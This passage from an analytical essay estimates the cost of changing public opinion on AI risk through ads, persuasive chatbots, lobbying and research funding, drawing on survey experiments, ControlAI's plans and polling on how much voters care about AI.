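> survival share = f + (1 − f) × 2^(−t/h)

The floor, f, is the share that never fades. If f is one quarter, the survival share at 30 days is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.0055, or about 25%. The cost per persuaded person then rises only about fourfold, from $10 to $39.

If there is a floor of this size, the half-life has little effect on how much of the opinion change remains at day 30. Doubling the half-life from 4 to 8 days raises the remaining share from 25% to 31%. Without a floor, the same change raises it from 0.55% to 7.4%, which cuts the cost per persuaded person by more than 90%.

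Exponential decay with a four-day half-life doesn't fit the data that the half-life came from. It implies that less than 0.1% of the effect is left after 42 days, while Hill and colleagues found 5 to 10%. When they fitted an exponential curve, the half-life was 11 days, which leaves 15% of the effect at 30 days and multiplies the cost per persuaded person by about 7. Using the four-day half-life in an exponential formula would overstate that cost by a factor of about 27 compared with the 11-day curve.

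About two fifths of chatbots' effect on policy opinions remained after one month in one study, and about a seventh remained after ten months in another. If both results lie on the same curve, the slower-fading part of the effect halves roughly every six months. Treating that part as permanent is then a tolerable approximation for a campaign that aims to influence a decision within a few months, but not for one that aims to change opinion for a decade.

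### The cost per person-year

A count of the people who are persuaded on day 30 doesn't include the time people spent persuaded before or after that day. A donor can avoid choosing a date by calculating the cost per person-year of changed opinion, which is total spending divided by the total years that people stay persuaded. One person persuaded for a year counts the same as twelve people persuaded for a month each.

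The calculation requires the average time for which a person stays persuaded, which is the area under the survival curve. For exponential decay:

> average duration = h / ln 2 = 4 / 0.693 = 5.8 days

People stay persuaded for 5.8 days on average, which is longer than the half-life because a few stay persuaded for weeks. One person-year of changed opinion then takes 365 / 5.8, or about 63 persuasions, which costs $630 at $10 each.

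If a quarter of the people persuaded stay persuaded all year and the rest do so for an average of 5.8 days, the overall average is 96 days in the first year (0.25 × 365 + 0.75 × 5.8). One person-year of changed opinion then takes about four persuasions, which cost $38. If that quarter instead halves every six months, the average falls to about 70 days and a person-year takes about five persuasions. The table compares several curves over the first year.

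| Curve | Effect left at 30 days | Average days persuaded | Persuasions per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, half-life 4 days | 0.55% | 5.8 | 63 |
| Exponential, half-life 11 days | 15% | 16 | 23 |
| Floor of 5%, half-life 4 days | 5.5% | 24 | 15 |
| Floor of 25%, half-life 4 days | 25% | 96 | 4 |
| Floor of 50%, half-life 4 days | 50% | 185 | 2 |

The exponential curve with an 11-day half-life leaves nearly three times as much of the effect at 30 days as the curve with a 5% floor, but it produces fewer days of changed opinion over the year. Researchers who compare two messages with a single follow-up at one month can therefore rank them in the wrong order. A second follow-up, at six months or later, would show whether the effect was still falling.

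An analyst has to calculate fading from the date the researchers measured the effect. In experiments that use election results, that date is often days or weeks after people saw the ads.

### What repeated advertising can and can't repair

Advertisers can sustain a fading effect by continuing to advertise. Suppose a campaign persuades 1,000 new people every day, and the effect fades to zero with a half-life of four days. The number of people persuaded at any one time rises toward 5,800 and passes nine tenths of that within two weeks. After that, new converts mostly replace people whose opinions have changed back. At $10 per persuasion, the campaign spends $3.65 million a year to keep about 5,800 people persuaded, or $630 per person. A single round of ads has the same cost per person-year, so repeating the ads doesn't lower it. If the campaign stops, half of these people lose their changed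 opinion within four days.

If a quarter of the effect is permanent, the same campaign has persuaded about 96,000 people after a year, and most of them stay persuaded when the ads stop. Hill and colleagues found a modest buildup of this kind in the 2000 presidential race. They estimated that if one candidate kept a steady advertising lead for six weeks, about half of the effect on Election Day would come from the last week's ads and half from what remained of the effect of earlier ones.

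Both calculations assume that the ads keep persuading people at the same rate, which is unlikely. Acronym's very heavy advertising in 2020 had little effect on turnout. Once a campaign has reached everyone open to its message, it can only try to win back people who have returned to their old opinions, and an ad they have already seen many times may not persuade them again.

Repetition might also make persuasion last longer by fixing the message in memory. Psychologists have tried to prolong persuasion in the laboratory by repeating messages, having people write out their reactions, or telling them that their peers were convinced. Hill and colleagues report that these methods often worked, but they see the use of such methods as a sign that lasting opinion change is hard to produce under ordinary conditions. Advertisers can repeat a message, but they can't make viewers write out their reactions.

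Repeated advertising is most useful when a campaign knows the date that matters, as with a ballot measure, and can spend most of its money in the last week or two. Most decisions about AI have no such date, so a campaign has to keep paying for ads until a decision comes up, or find a message with a larger lasting effect.

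## Dollar figures per persuaded person, published and worked out

The Texas television ads cost under $5 per persuaded person, but the effect was gone about a week later. A donor who wants lasting change needs a figure that accounts for this fading, and few researchers have published one. Chen and colleagues estimate $100 per voter for campaign ads and $48 to $74 for AI chatbots. The 2026 journal version gives $48 to $75 for chatbots, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*. These estimates depend on a few deliberately cautious assumptions about ads and a generous one about chatbots, and other reasonable assumptions would make ads cheaper.

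### Where the $100 comes from

The researchers ran two survey experiments with 10,417 participants in total. In the first, in December 2024, some people watched the three-minute video in favor of in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants. Others discussed the subject with a chatbot that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Five weeks later, 3,412 of the 5,150 participants answered the same questions again. The chatbot raised support by about 13 percentage points at first and 5 points at the follow-up, about as much as the video both times.

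The second experiment used real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds, a newer version of Claude, and three issues: tuition, the minimum wage, and which restrooms transgender people may use. The ads moved opinion by 10 to 19 points, depending on the issue, and the chatbot moved it by 6 to 20. The researchers didn't interview these participants again, so the cost estimate uses the 5 points from the first experiment.

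That is the average effect on everyone assigned to watch the video, whether or not it changed their minds. To estimate how much weaker the effect would be in an ordinary ad, Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners what share of it would remain if the video ran as a YouTube ad that viewers can't skip. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest, which reduces the effect from 5 points to 0.05.

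The estimate uses a CPM (cost per thousand impressions) of $50, which practitioners reported paying around the 2024 election. Google's own figures for such ads range from $2.70 to $8.10. At $50, one impression costs $0.05, and dividing that by 0.0005 persuaded people per impression gives $100 per persuaded person.

The table shows what the same calculation gives with the other answers and prices they collected.

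| Share of the survey effect that carries over | CPM $50 | CPM $8.10 | CPM $2.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (lowest answer) | $100 | $16 | $5 |
| 14% (median answer) | $7 | $1.16 | $0.39 |
| 60% (highest answer) | $1.67 | $0.27 | $0.09 |

The $100 result is the highest of the nine and more than 1,000 times the lowest. Chen and colleagues chose the 1% discount because field experiments often find tiny effects and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. Field results from other kinds of election suggest when each discount is realistic. Applied to the immediate effect of 13 points, the lowest answer, 1%, gives 0.13 points. This matches the average that Kalla and Broockman found for general elections, so the 1% discount fits a contest between parties. The median answer, 14%, gives 1.8 points, close to the 1.9 points found for mail sent in ballot measure campaigns, so it fits an issue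 without party labels.

The estimate has smaller problems too. It combines the effect of a three-minute video with the price of an ordinary, much shorter ad, so the true cost could be higher. On the other hand, the experts estimated the effect a day after viewing, so their discount already includes a day of fading, which the five-week figure counts again. The appendix also reports larger gains from the video than the main text does, 15.7 points at first and 7 points after five weeks. Using the 7-point gain lowers the cost for ads from $100 to $71. The share of the initial gain in supporters that lasted five weeks also rises, from under 40% to 45%.

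All of these costs are per person still persuaded after five weeks. If the researchers had used the immediate effect of 13 points, ads would have cost $38 per persuaded person and chatbots $18 to $28. The paper refers to voters and votes, but it measured support for a policy in a survey.

### Why the chatbots look cheaper

A chatbot can persuade only people who agree to talk to it, so Chen and colleagues tried three ways of recruiting them:

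- They spent $199.74 on Meta ads that invited people to chat. The ads reached 14,523 accounts and got 650 clicks, but only 55 people typed anything to the chatbot. With about $0.05 for running the model, each conversation cost $3.68.
- They ran ads that offered $1 for a conversation. Most people who came typed nothing, and the 102 who typed something cost $2.64 each.
- They estimated that a campaign could recruit people through Prolific, a website for paid survey participants, for $2.39 each.

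Dividing these costs by 5 points gives $74, $53 and $48. Unlike the calculation for ads, this one applies no discount. It assumes that people who come from Facebook and type one sentence are as persuadable as paid participants, whose median conversation ran to four or five messages. The researchers acknowledge that this may make the chatbots look more cost-effective than they are, and they noticed in the transcripts that people from Meta engaged less than people from Prolific.

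The ranking depends almost entirely on this difference in treatment. At a CPM of $50, ads match the cheapest chatbot route if 2.1% of their survey effect carries over. At the experts' median estimate of 14%, ads cost $7 per persuaded person, about a seventh as much as the cheapest chatbot route, even if the chatbots' effect isn't discounted.

Ads are also easier to scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that recruited all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters. Showing the paid Meta ad to half of American adults would gain about 57,000. YouTube estimated that a month of ads could reach 42 million people. Reaching that many would gain 21,000 supporters with the 1% discount and 294,000 with the 14% discount.

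### Newer chatbots

Newer models may be more persuasive than the ones behind these figures. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and concluded that the models outperform campaign ads. In the first of two experiments, chatbots raised support for in-state tuition by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 points for a short video. On the minimum wage, they moved opinion by 13.6 points, but a technical fault showed participants a blank page instead of the competing ad. The researchers therefore used the ad's effect from the 2025 paper. Reweighting that effect to match the new participants lowered it from 9.7 points to 5.9.

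Most of the chatbots' lead comes from these lower numbers for ads. In the 2025 paper, the chatbot's effect on support for in-state tuition was also 20.3 points, while the ad's was 19.1. On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect rose only from 12.5 to 13.6 points. The newer models may still be more persuasive, since the older ones had long instructions based on the training of human canvassers, while half of the newer ones were simply told to persuade.

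The second experiment, in November 2025, had chatbots argue against whatever each participant already believed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 points, and Grok 4 the smallest, at 11.8. The experiment included no ads for comparison. Neither experiment had a follow-up or measured costs, so their results can't directly update the $48 to $74 range.

Even a large advantage in persuasion wouldn't make up for the cost of recruiting people to talk to a chatbot. The chatbots were 2.3 times as persuasive as the ad on the issue of the minimum wage, but a conversation costs 48 to 74 times as much as an ad impression at a CPM of $50, and the gap is wider at ordinary, lower CPMs.

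Chatbots compare better with canvassing, where a campaign pays for one conversation at a time. Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 professional canvassers from a British firm try to persuade people in text conversations. The canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points, and AI moved them 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

### Three cases for AI risk ads

No one seems to have published a comparable figure for ads about AI risk, but the evidence on ad prices, persuasion and how its effects fade can be used to work out illustrative ones. The six cases below leave out production and staff costs and assume that everyone the campaign reaches sees the ad ten times. Miotti and colleagues consider 7 to 10 exposures the minimum for someone to remember a message. The first three rows use round numbers that a campaign planner might start with, and the last three adjust those numbers to fit the evidence.

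| Case | CPM | Ten exposures | Persuasion effect (points) | Share left after a month | Cost per person still persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable, round numbers | $3 | $0.03 | 5 | 50% | $1.20 |
| Central, round numbers | $9 | $0.09 | 1 | 25% | $36 |
| Unfavorable, round numbers | $23 | $0.23 | 0.2 | 10% | $1,150 |
| Favorable, adjusted | $3 | $0.03 | 2 | 50% | $3 |
| Central, adjusted | $9 | $0.09 | 0.7 | 15% | $86 |
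| Unfavorable, adjusted | $23 | $0.23 | 0.1 | 5% | $4,600 |

The prices are Miotti and colleagues' low, average and high prices for YouTube, and they need no adjustment. Google's range of $2.70 to $8.10 suggests the low and average prices are realistic. A campaign that competes with candidates for airtime in an election year might pay $50, which would raise the unfavorable figure to $10,000.

An effect of 5 points is too optimistic. Among advertising field experiments, only the Texas television campaign came close, and its effect faded far too quickly to justify a 50% survival share. The adjusted favorable case uses 2 points, roughly the effect of mailings in ballot measure campaigns. The central case uses 0.7 points, the average from four experiments with digital ads. The unfavorable case uses 0.1 points, close to the average effect in general elections.

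The survival shares also needed lowering. Half of the effect of reading an op-ed for several minutes lasted a month, so 50% is a reasonable best case for an unusually memorable ad. For an ordinary ad, 25% is generous. The central case uses 15%, which is what an 11-day half-life leaves after 30 days. The unfavorable case uses 5%, the low end of what remained of the presidential ads' effect after six weeks.

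The adjustments raise the central figure from $36 to $86. Almost all the inputs to that figure come from ads about candidates. If people respond to AI risk as they do to an unfamiliar ballot measure, the effect could be 2 points instead of 0.7, which would lower the figure to $30. If AI risk becomes a partisan issue and the effect drops to 0.13 points, the figure would rise to about $460.

The adjusted central figure is close to the $100 from Chen and colleagues, but mostly by coincidence. They assumed one expensive impression and an effect of 0.05 points after five weeks, whereas the central case assumes ten cheap impressions and an effect of about 0.1 points after a month. At Google's prices, Chen and colleagues' method would give $5 to $16.

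The favorable and unfavorable cases differ by a factor of about 1,500. Prices account for a factor of nearly 8, the survival share for 10 and the persuasion effect for 20. A campaign would reach either extreme only if all three were at the same end of their ranges, favorable or unfavorable.

### Production and staff

Fixed costs can matter more than the price of impressions in a small campaign. Suppose a group spends $50,000 making and testing a video, then runs it under the assumptions of the adjusted central case.

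| People reached | Cost of impressions | Fixed cost per person | Cost per person still persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $9,000 | $0.50 | $562 |
| 1 million | $90,000 | $0.05 | $133 |
| 10 million | $900,000 | $0.005 | $90 |

The smallest campaign would leave about 105 people still persuaded after a month. A donor would have little reason to fund it except to learn whether the video works before paying to show it more widely.

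At the scale ControlAI proposes, including the cost of the six marketing staff would raise the central figure from $86 to between $89 and $92. Counting the group's whole $50 million budget, instead of only the $16 million for advertising, would raise it to $268, but this would overstate the cost of the advertising because much of the budget pays for briefing lawmakers and other work.

ControlAI's own targets suggest a much lower cost per person. The group has 180,000 email subscribers and thinks it could have 2 million within a year on the larger budget. If the $16 million of advertising brought in all the new subscribers, each would cost about $9. In the adjusted central case, the same money leaves about 187,000 people persuaded after a month, roughly a tenth as many. Both numbers could be right, since someone who already worries about AI can subscribe without changing their mind. About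 2% of subscribers act when ControlAI asks them to contact a lawmaker, so the list may be more useful for political pressure than for persuasion.

### Ads that lead to a chatbot

A campaign can also use ads to send people to a chatbot that makes the full argument. The AI Safety and Governance Fund, a small nonprofit run by Mikhail Samin, does this with long text ads on Reddit. Its chatbot answers questions and objections about why AI might kill everyone. About 5% of the people who see the ads click, at a cost "as low as $0.10 (always under $0.50)" per click, according to *Preventing AI from killing everyone*, a page the Fund shares with an affiliated group, AIGSI.

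Prices of $0.10 to $0.50 per click are believable. At a 5% click rate, they work out to a CPM of $5 to $25, about the same range as on YouTube. In the Meta campaign by Chen and colleagues, 4.5% of the accounts reached produced a click, at $0.31 per click.

The Fund's evidence of persuasion is much weaker. Its chatbot asks users to rate its replies from 0 to 10. The average rating is 4.46 and the median is 5, which the AI Safety and Governance Fund's *AI could end humanity* presents as users moving nearly halfway toward completely changing their minds. An average rating of 4.46 out of 10 doesn't mean a 44.6% chance of persuading someone, so it doesn't support dividing the $0.10 by 0.446 to get $0.22 per persuaded person.

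The question is "How helpful was this?", but the scale runs from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind." A user might choose 5 because they found the answer fairly useful but still disagreed with it, or because they already agreed and learned something new. One user who chose 0 explained that they had been convinced before they arrived. The scale also doesn't record which way a person's mind changed, and even a real shift of half the scale wouldn't show how many people switched sides.

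The average is also based on only 24 ratings (Samin 2025, *We automatically change people's minds on the AI threat*). It excludes people who closed the page before the question appeared or ignored it, and they may well have been the least impressed. The site also asked for users' age and profession before answering, which put off at least one visitor who otherwise liked it. Some ratings came from people who hadn't arrived through an ad. In the discussion under *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, a LessWrong version of the announcement, Samin wrote that most of the zeros seemed to come from people who were already convinced, and that the average among visitors from ads was noticeably higher. That may be true, but it leaves fewer than 24 ratings from the people a donor would be paying to reach.

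The Fund had no control group, so it can't tell how people would have answered after reading an ordinary article or a chatbot's views on something else. A commenter suggested having users list possible causes of human extinction before and after the conversation, as the Existential Risk Observatory did in its surveys. That would at least record how each person's answers changed, but the Fund would still need a control group.

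The Fund acknowledges some of these limits on its Manifund funding page, where it says that it doesn't know how much people change their minds in the long run and would need a larger budget to measure this. Samin also expected visitor surveys to be uninformative because of who chooses to answer. Dickens supported the project on Manifund partly because so little data exists on which messages work. The Fund had raised about $23,000 at that point, less than half of what it thought it needed.

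The click prices can still be used to estimate a cost per conversation. In the unpaid Meta campaign, about 8.5% of the people who clicked typed something to the chatbot. If the same share of the Fund's visitors do, a conversation costs $1.18 to $5.91 in advertising. Adding $0.05 for running the model and assuming that 5 in 100 users are still persuaded five weeks later, as in the tuition experiment, gives about $25 to $119 per persuaded person. The calculation doesn't use the Fund's ratings, and its persuasion effect comes from paid participants who were discussing a different subject.

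The chatbot may also cost much more than $0.05 per conversation to run. Samin gave it 290,000 tokens of background material, and AI companies charge by the token, a unit of text that is usually shorter than a word. At an assumed $1 per million tokens, processing all the material for each reply would cost $0.29, or $1.45 for a conversation with five replies. That would raise the low estimate from $25 to about $53, although companies often charge less for text that a model has already processed. The Fund's published costs also leave out labor, because nobody there takes a salary, not even the people who work full-time. With a budget of $23,000, the Fund would spend more on a normal wage for even one of them than on all the ads.

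## Comparison with lobbying, fellowships and research grants

A donor with $1 million could persuade about 28,000 people at the round-number central price of $36 each, or about 12,000 at the adjusted price of $86. The same money would pay five lobbyists for a year at a full cost of $200,000 each, or one or two senior AI researchers. Choosing between these is difficult because advertising changes opinions, while lobbying gets meetings and sometimes votes, fellowships train people, and research grants produce findings.

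Comparing advertising with lobbying, fellowships and research grants requires a common unit, such as the cost of lowering the probability of a catastrophe by one in a million, or 0.0001 percentage points. A $10 million program that lowers the probability from 10% to 9.999% achieves ten such reductions at $1 million each.

The unit is easy to define, but nobody can observe the probability, so every use of the money requires a guess about how its output affects the risk. For an opinion to reduce the risk, it has to influence a law that makes AI safer, while a research finding has to work on future systems and companies have to use it. The Counterfactual, a newsletter that proposes spending billions on media and political work, argues that technical safety advances are effectively optional unless legislation requires companies to adopt them. This slightly overstates the case, since companies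 have commercial reasons to want models that follow instructions, but research, like advertising, does depend on other people acting on it.

### From a persuaded person to a lawmaker

ControlAI has published figures for some of the steps between showing someone an advertisement and reaching a lawmaker. It has 180,000 email subscribers, and 30,000 supporters have used its website to send more than 200,000 messages to their lawmakers. If all 30,000 are subscribers, one subscriber in six has written at least once. These supporters have sent an average of about seven messages each, but an American who writes to a representative and two senators sends three at a time, so someone who sent seven may have written on only two or three occasions.

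At ControlAI's 2% response rate, an email asking subscribers to contact a lawmaker now gets 3,600 people to do so. If the list grew to the hoped-for 2 million, it would get 40,000. If all 40,000 were Americans and wrote to their representative and both senators, the average House office would get about 90 messages and the average Senate office about 800. ControlAI would concentrate on selected states, perhaps swing states, so some offices would get many more.

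This assumes that new supporters are as active as the early ones, who were probably the keenest. Miotti and colleagues think it is safe to assume that the response rate won't fall by a factor of ten. If it did, 4,000 people would respond to each email, hardly more than today, despite 1.8 million more subscribers.

Persuading people is an expensive way to produce these messages. At about $9 per new subscriber and a 2% response rate, ControlAI would pay about $440 for each person who responds to an email. If persuaded people cost $36 each and responded at the same rate, each response would cost $1,800, and the campaign would still need their email addresses. A group that wants lawmakers to hear from constituents should therefore look for people who already agree with it.

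ControlAI's figures cover messages sent to lawmakers but not the effect of those messages on votes. An office that receives 800 copies of the same text may treat them as fewer than 800 separate opinions.

### Support without salience

In a Fox News poll in May 2026, nearly 8 in 10 registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Other polls from the same year suggest that few of these people vote on the issue.

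For Yale Youth Poll's *What young voters think about Trump, ICE, Israel, and AI* (2026), Yale undergraduates surveyed 3,429 registered voters in March, 2,008 of them aged 18 to 34. They showed each person several pairs of issues from a list of 30 and asked which mattered more to their vote. Voters chose AI in 24% of the pairs that included it, compared with 84% for the cost of living and 75% for health care. This doesn't mean that a quarter of voters consider AI a priority. An issue of average importance would win about half of its pairings, so AI was near the bottom, a little below China.

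Polls give very different measures of how much AI matters to voters, depending on the question. After the November midterms, a Republican pollster found that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But when the same pollster asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. CBS News (2026, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*) reported that over half of voters called AI data centers a major factor in their vote, but that voters could name as many major factors as they liked and about nine in ten named government corruption.

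The 1% figure is probably the best guide to whether a politician would fear losing a seat over AI, because it counts people for whom no other issue mattered more. If newly persuaded people care as little about AI as existing supporters do, a campaign has to persuade 100 people to gain one who votes mainly on AI. At $36 per persuaded person, gaining that voter costs $3,600.

Persuaded people could differ widely from the average. Someone whom an ad has just convinced that AI could kill everyone might care far more than someone who vaguely favors regulation. Miotti and colleagues are betting on this when they insist on talking only about extinction. The Counterfactual favors funding existing groups with separate complaints, such as parents angry about chatbots, privacy advocates and workers who fear losing their jobs. These groups already care about their own issues, so the money wouldn't have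 to create that concern, but it might win laws on chatbots and surveillance that do little about catastrophic risk. No published experiment seems to have measured what either approach costs per person who starts to vote or write to lawmakers because of AI.

### What a briefing costs

Lobbyists can speak directly to lawmakers instead of going through the public. In Canada, ControlAI's only staff member, who had no previous policy experience, briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year and helped bring about several parliamentary hearings on the risks of AI. At an assumed full cost of $200,000 a year, that is about $1,100 per lawmaker. In the United States, roughly one staff member met 18 members of Congress in five months and briefed more than 90 congressional offices, mostly by speaking to aides. At the same rate, that is about $4,600 per member of Congress, or about $930 per office.

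A donor could persuade 128 people, at $36 each, for the price of one meeting with a member of Congress. Spread evenly across the country, those people would number fewer than one for every three House districts. The meeting looks like the better purchase unless it has almost no effect on the lawmaker.

Some evidence suggests that briefings have an effect. In the UK, more than 110 lawmakers, half of those ControlAI briefed, went on to support its campaign statement. ControlAI also counts 21 occasions on which a British lawmaker it had briefed spoke or wrote publicly about extinction risk or preventing superintelligence. But the statement asks for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems and doesn't mention a ban, which is ControlAI's actual goal. Supporting it also demands very little of a lawmaker. One skeptic of the plan pointed out that politicians are good at saying reassuring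 things in private without acting on them.

The price of a meeting may also rise. ControlAI says that on a $50 million budget, 18 full-time staff could meet every member of Congress within three to six months. At the rate of the first five months, they would need more than eight months. The members who agreed to meet first were probably the most interested, which would make the rest slower to reach. Miotti and colleagues expect the pace to increase instead, because new staff inherit better materials and can tell each lawmaker how many others have already signed up. This has apparently happened in Britain, but it is harder to get attention in Congress.

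Economists can calculate a return on lobbying when a company lobbies for a tax break, since the spending and the tax saving are both in dollars. For AI, The Counterfactual gives the example of the chipmaker Nvidia, which spent $4.97 million on lobbying in 2025, seven times as much as in 2024. The Trump administration then weakened controls on chip exports, and a bipartisan bill to tighten them failed in negotiations between the House and Senate. If lobbying caused both outcomes, it was very cheap. But the administration may have wanted to sell more chips anyway, and one successful company is weak evidence of the average return, which also depends on the companies that lobbied and lost.

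According to The Counterfactual, the AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, spent $310,000. A donor could conclude that another dollar for safety lobbying would have a large effect because so little is spent now, or that it would have little effect against the industry's spending. ControlAI's access to lawmakers in three countries supports the first view more strongly than the spending gap supports the second.

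### Training people and paying for research

A fellowship's cost per participant isn't the cost of a new researcher. Some participants never find a job in the field, and others would have found one without the program:

> cost per additional researcher = cost per participant / (share who get jobs × share who wouldn't have otherwise)

Suppose a program costs $40,000 per participant, half of the participants get research jobs, and 30% of those who get jobs would not have done so without the program. Each additional researcher then costs about $267,000, nearly seven times the cost per participant. All three inputs are invented for illustration. The 30% is the most uncertain, because program staff can count graduates' jobs but can't observe what would have happened without the program.

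The number of AI safety researchers may be limited more by jobs than by training places. Applications to MATS, a large fellowship for AI safety research, have been growing by 80% a year, while the number of people doing the research has grown by about 25%. The Counterfactual says that fellowships have mentors and research managers but nobody responsible for finding graduates jobs, so some people go from one fellowship to another. If so, paying for staff to help graduates find jobs could produce more researchers per dollar than paying for more fellowship places.

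To compare a researcher with a persuaded person, a donor has to assume how much a year of research reduces the risk. A simple model assumes that every doubling of the total research effort removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. Proponents have suggested 5 to 10%, without any measurement behind it. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, a 5% reduction per doubling and 15,000 researcher-years of work in total:

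> reduction per researcher-year = 0.10 × 0.05 / (15,000 × ln 2) ≈ 0.48 in a million

According to The Counterfactual, most senior researchers at AI companies earn $500,000 to $1 million a year, and safety organizations would have to pay about as much to hire them. If such a person does an average amount of useful research, each one-in-a-million reduction costs about $1 million to $2.1 million. A researcher twice as productive costs half as much per reduction.

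The fellowship in the example gives a similar figure. In the 3.6 years before very advanced AI arrives, a new graduate might do as much work as an average researcher does in 1.7 years, which would lower the risk by about 0.82 in a million. Training costs $267,000, and employing the researcher at $150,000 a year costs another $540,000. The total of $807,000 works out to about $1 million per one-in-a-million reduction. If doubling the amount of research removes only 1% of the remaining risk, every cost per reduction given here is five times higher. If most current research turns out not to apply to future systems, there is no limit to how much higher these costs could be.

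### The published figures

An online discussion of AI safety funding includes estimates of $1.2 million and $2.5 million per one-in-a-million reduction in risk. Both depend heavily on judgment, so they are less suitable as benchmarks than their apparent precision suggests.

The $1.2 million comes from a website that compares how many lives different donors have saved, using estimates its creator produces with AI models. For another cause on the site, emergency food production after a nuclear war or similar disaster, the models tripled an earlier cost estimate because it described a hypothetical project instead of a donation to an existing organization. They then doubled the cost for related projects with weaker evidence. A representative of ALLFED, a nonprofit that works on emergency food, replied that the first adjustment should have lowered the cost.

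The $2.5 million is the median result from academic papers that compared ALLFED's work with AI safety. It is the cost once the world has spent $3 billion on AI safety, an assumption from around 2021 that now looks low. ALLFED's representative said the two figures were in "pretty good agreement." They differ only by a factor of two, but both are guesses, and their agreement doesn't show that either is right.

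The original food estimate, by Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities, gives a better idea of the uncertainty. Buhl spent 15 to 20 hours on it and put the cost at about $2.6 million per one-in-a-million reduction, with a 70% confidence interval from $22,000 to $27 million. The top of that interval is more than 1,200 times the bottom, similar to the factor of about 1,500 between the favorable and unfavorable cases for advertising. Research is therefore not clearly a safer choice for a donor than advertising.

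Simple mistakes can also go unnoticed. A model of AI safety careers on the same forum, which drew on sources found with the help of AI, listed 0.75% as a well-known forecasting group's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. A member of the group later pointed out that its estimate was 25%. Correcting this one input multiplies the model's estimate of the value of a career in AI safety by 33.

Even $2.5 million is very cheap by the usual standards of government policy. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. At that value, lowering everyone's risk of death by one in a million is worth $10 per person, or about $3.4 billion for the United States. In most of the cases he models, it is worth spending at least 1% of national income a year to reduce existential risk from AI, even if future generations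 are given no weight. This supports spending more on AI safety overall, but it doesn't help a donor choose between advertising and research, because both could easily be worth their cost by this standard.

### What a persuaded person has to contribute

At $36 each, $1.2 million of advertising persuades about 33,000 people. If research can lower the probability of catastrophe by one in a million for the same money, each person persuaded has to lower it by about 1 in 33 billion for advertising to match research. If the reduction through research costs $2.5 million instead, that money persuades about 69,000 people, and each has to lower the probability by only 1 in 69 billion.

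A campaign that persuaded 10 million Americans, about 4% of adults, at $36 each would cost $360 million. Spent on research, the same money would buy 300 one-in-a-million reductions in the risk of catastrophe, or 0.03 percentage points in total. If the risk is 10% and an international ban on superintelligence would remove all of it, the campaign would match that reduction by raising the chance of a ban by 0.3 percentage points.

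| Cost per person still persuaded after a month | People persuaded for $1.2 million | Rise in the chance of a ban needed from 10 million people |
|---|---|---|
| $3 (favorable, adjusted) | 400,000 | 0.025 points |
| $36 (central, round numbers) | 33,000 | 0.3 points |
| $86 (central, adjusted) | 14,000 | 0.7 points |
| $4,600 (unfavorable, adjusted) | 260 | 38 points |

If 10 million people all cared enough to vote on the issue, they could easily achieve a rise of 0.3 or 0.7 points. If 1% of them did, the campaign would have produced 100,000 such voters spread over the whole country. That might be enough in a close primary or two, but it is a weak basis for an international treaty.

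These prices are also per person still persuaded after one month. If the decision is two years away and the remaining effect halves every six months, the price per person still persuaded by then goes from $36 to about $510, and the required increase in the chance of a ban goes from 0.3 to more than 4 percentage points. Advertising then looks worse than research unless the campaign waits until a decision is close.

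A ban might also remove only part of the risk, because it could arrive late, exclude some countries or collapse. If it removed half, the required rise in the ban's chances would double. The comparison stays roughly the same for donors who think the risk is much lower than 10%, because a lower risk reduces the value of a ban and of research by the same factor.

### ControlAI's 10%

Miotti and colleagues claim far larger effects than these break-even numbers. They estimate that a budget of $50 million a year would give them about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban on superintelligence in the next few years, and that $500 million a year would raise the chance to about 30%. If "a few years" means three, and assuming again that a ban would remove a 10% risk, the smaller budget works out to $15,000 per one-in-a-million reduction in risk, one-eightieth of the lower research figure.

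Readers first objected to the probabilities, which a footnote described as "produced mostly by gut feeling." One asked whether the group had a record of accurate forecasts, even if only in annual reports that had correctly predicted costs and results. Another said the plan gave no reason to believe the larger budget's chance was 30% rather than 3%, 0.3% or 0.003%.

The authors replied that two of them had guessed separately and both had arrived at about 10% and 30%. One of them had first listed the obstacles and given each a probability, but worried that he could make the total as low as he liked by adding more steps. He settled on a figure that felt right, which was lower than his guess before the exercise. He also argued that any model of something as chaotic as public opinion ultimately rests on gut feeling. ControlAI changed the title of its post, which had featured the 10%.

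It is reasonable to guess when there is no data, and the authors were open about it. But two colleagues who share a strategy will tend to make similar guesses, so their agreement adds little. The list of obstacles makes 10% look demanding:

- ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing very fast.
- Its minimum estimates, such as the number of impressions per dollar, turn out to be right.
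- It proves its approach at $50 million a year and keeps raising that much.
- The issue becomes one of the ten most important to the public in the United States and two or three other major countries.
- Governments that support a ban understand the danger well enough to take effective action.
- The major powers join the ban, or its supporters are strong enough to deter countries that stay out.

An overall chance of 10% requires the six steps to have an average probability of about 68%, each given success at the earlier ones. An average of 50% would make the overall chance 1.6%. AI lost three quarters of its pairings in the Yale poll, so even 50% looks high for the top-ten condition.

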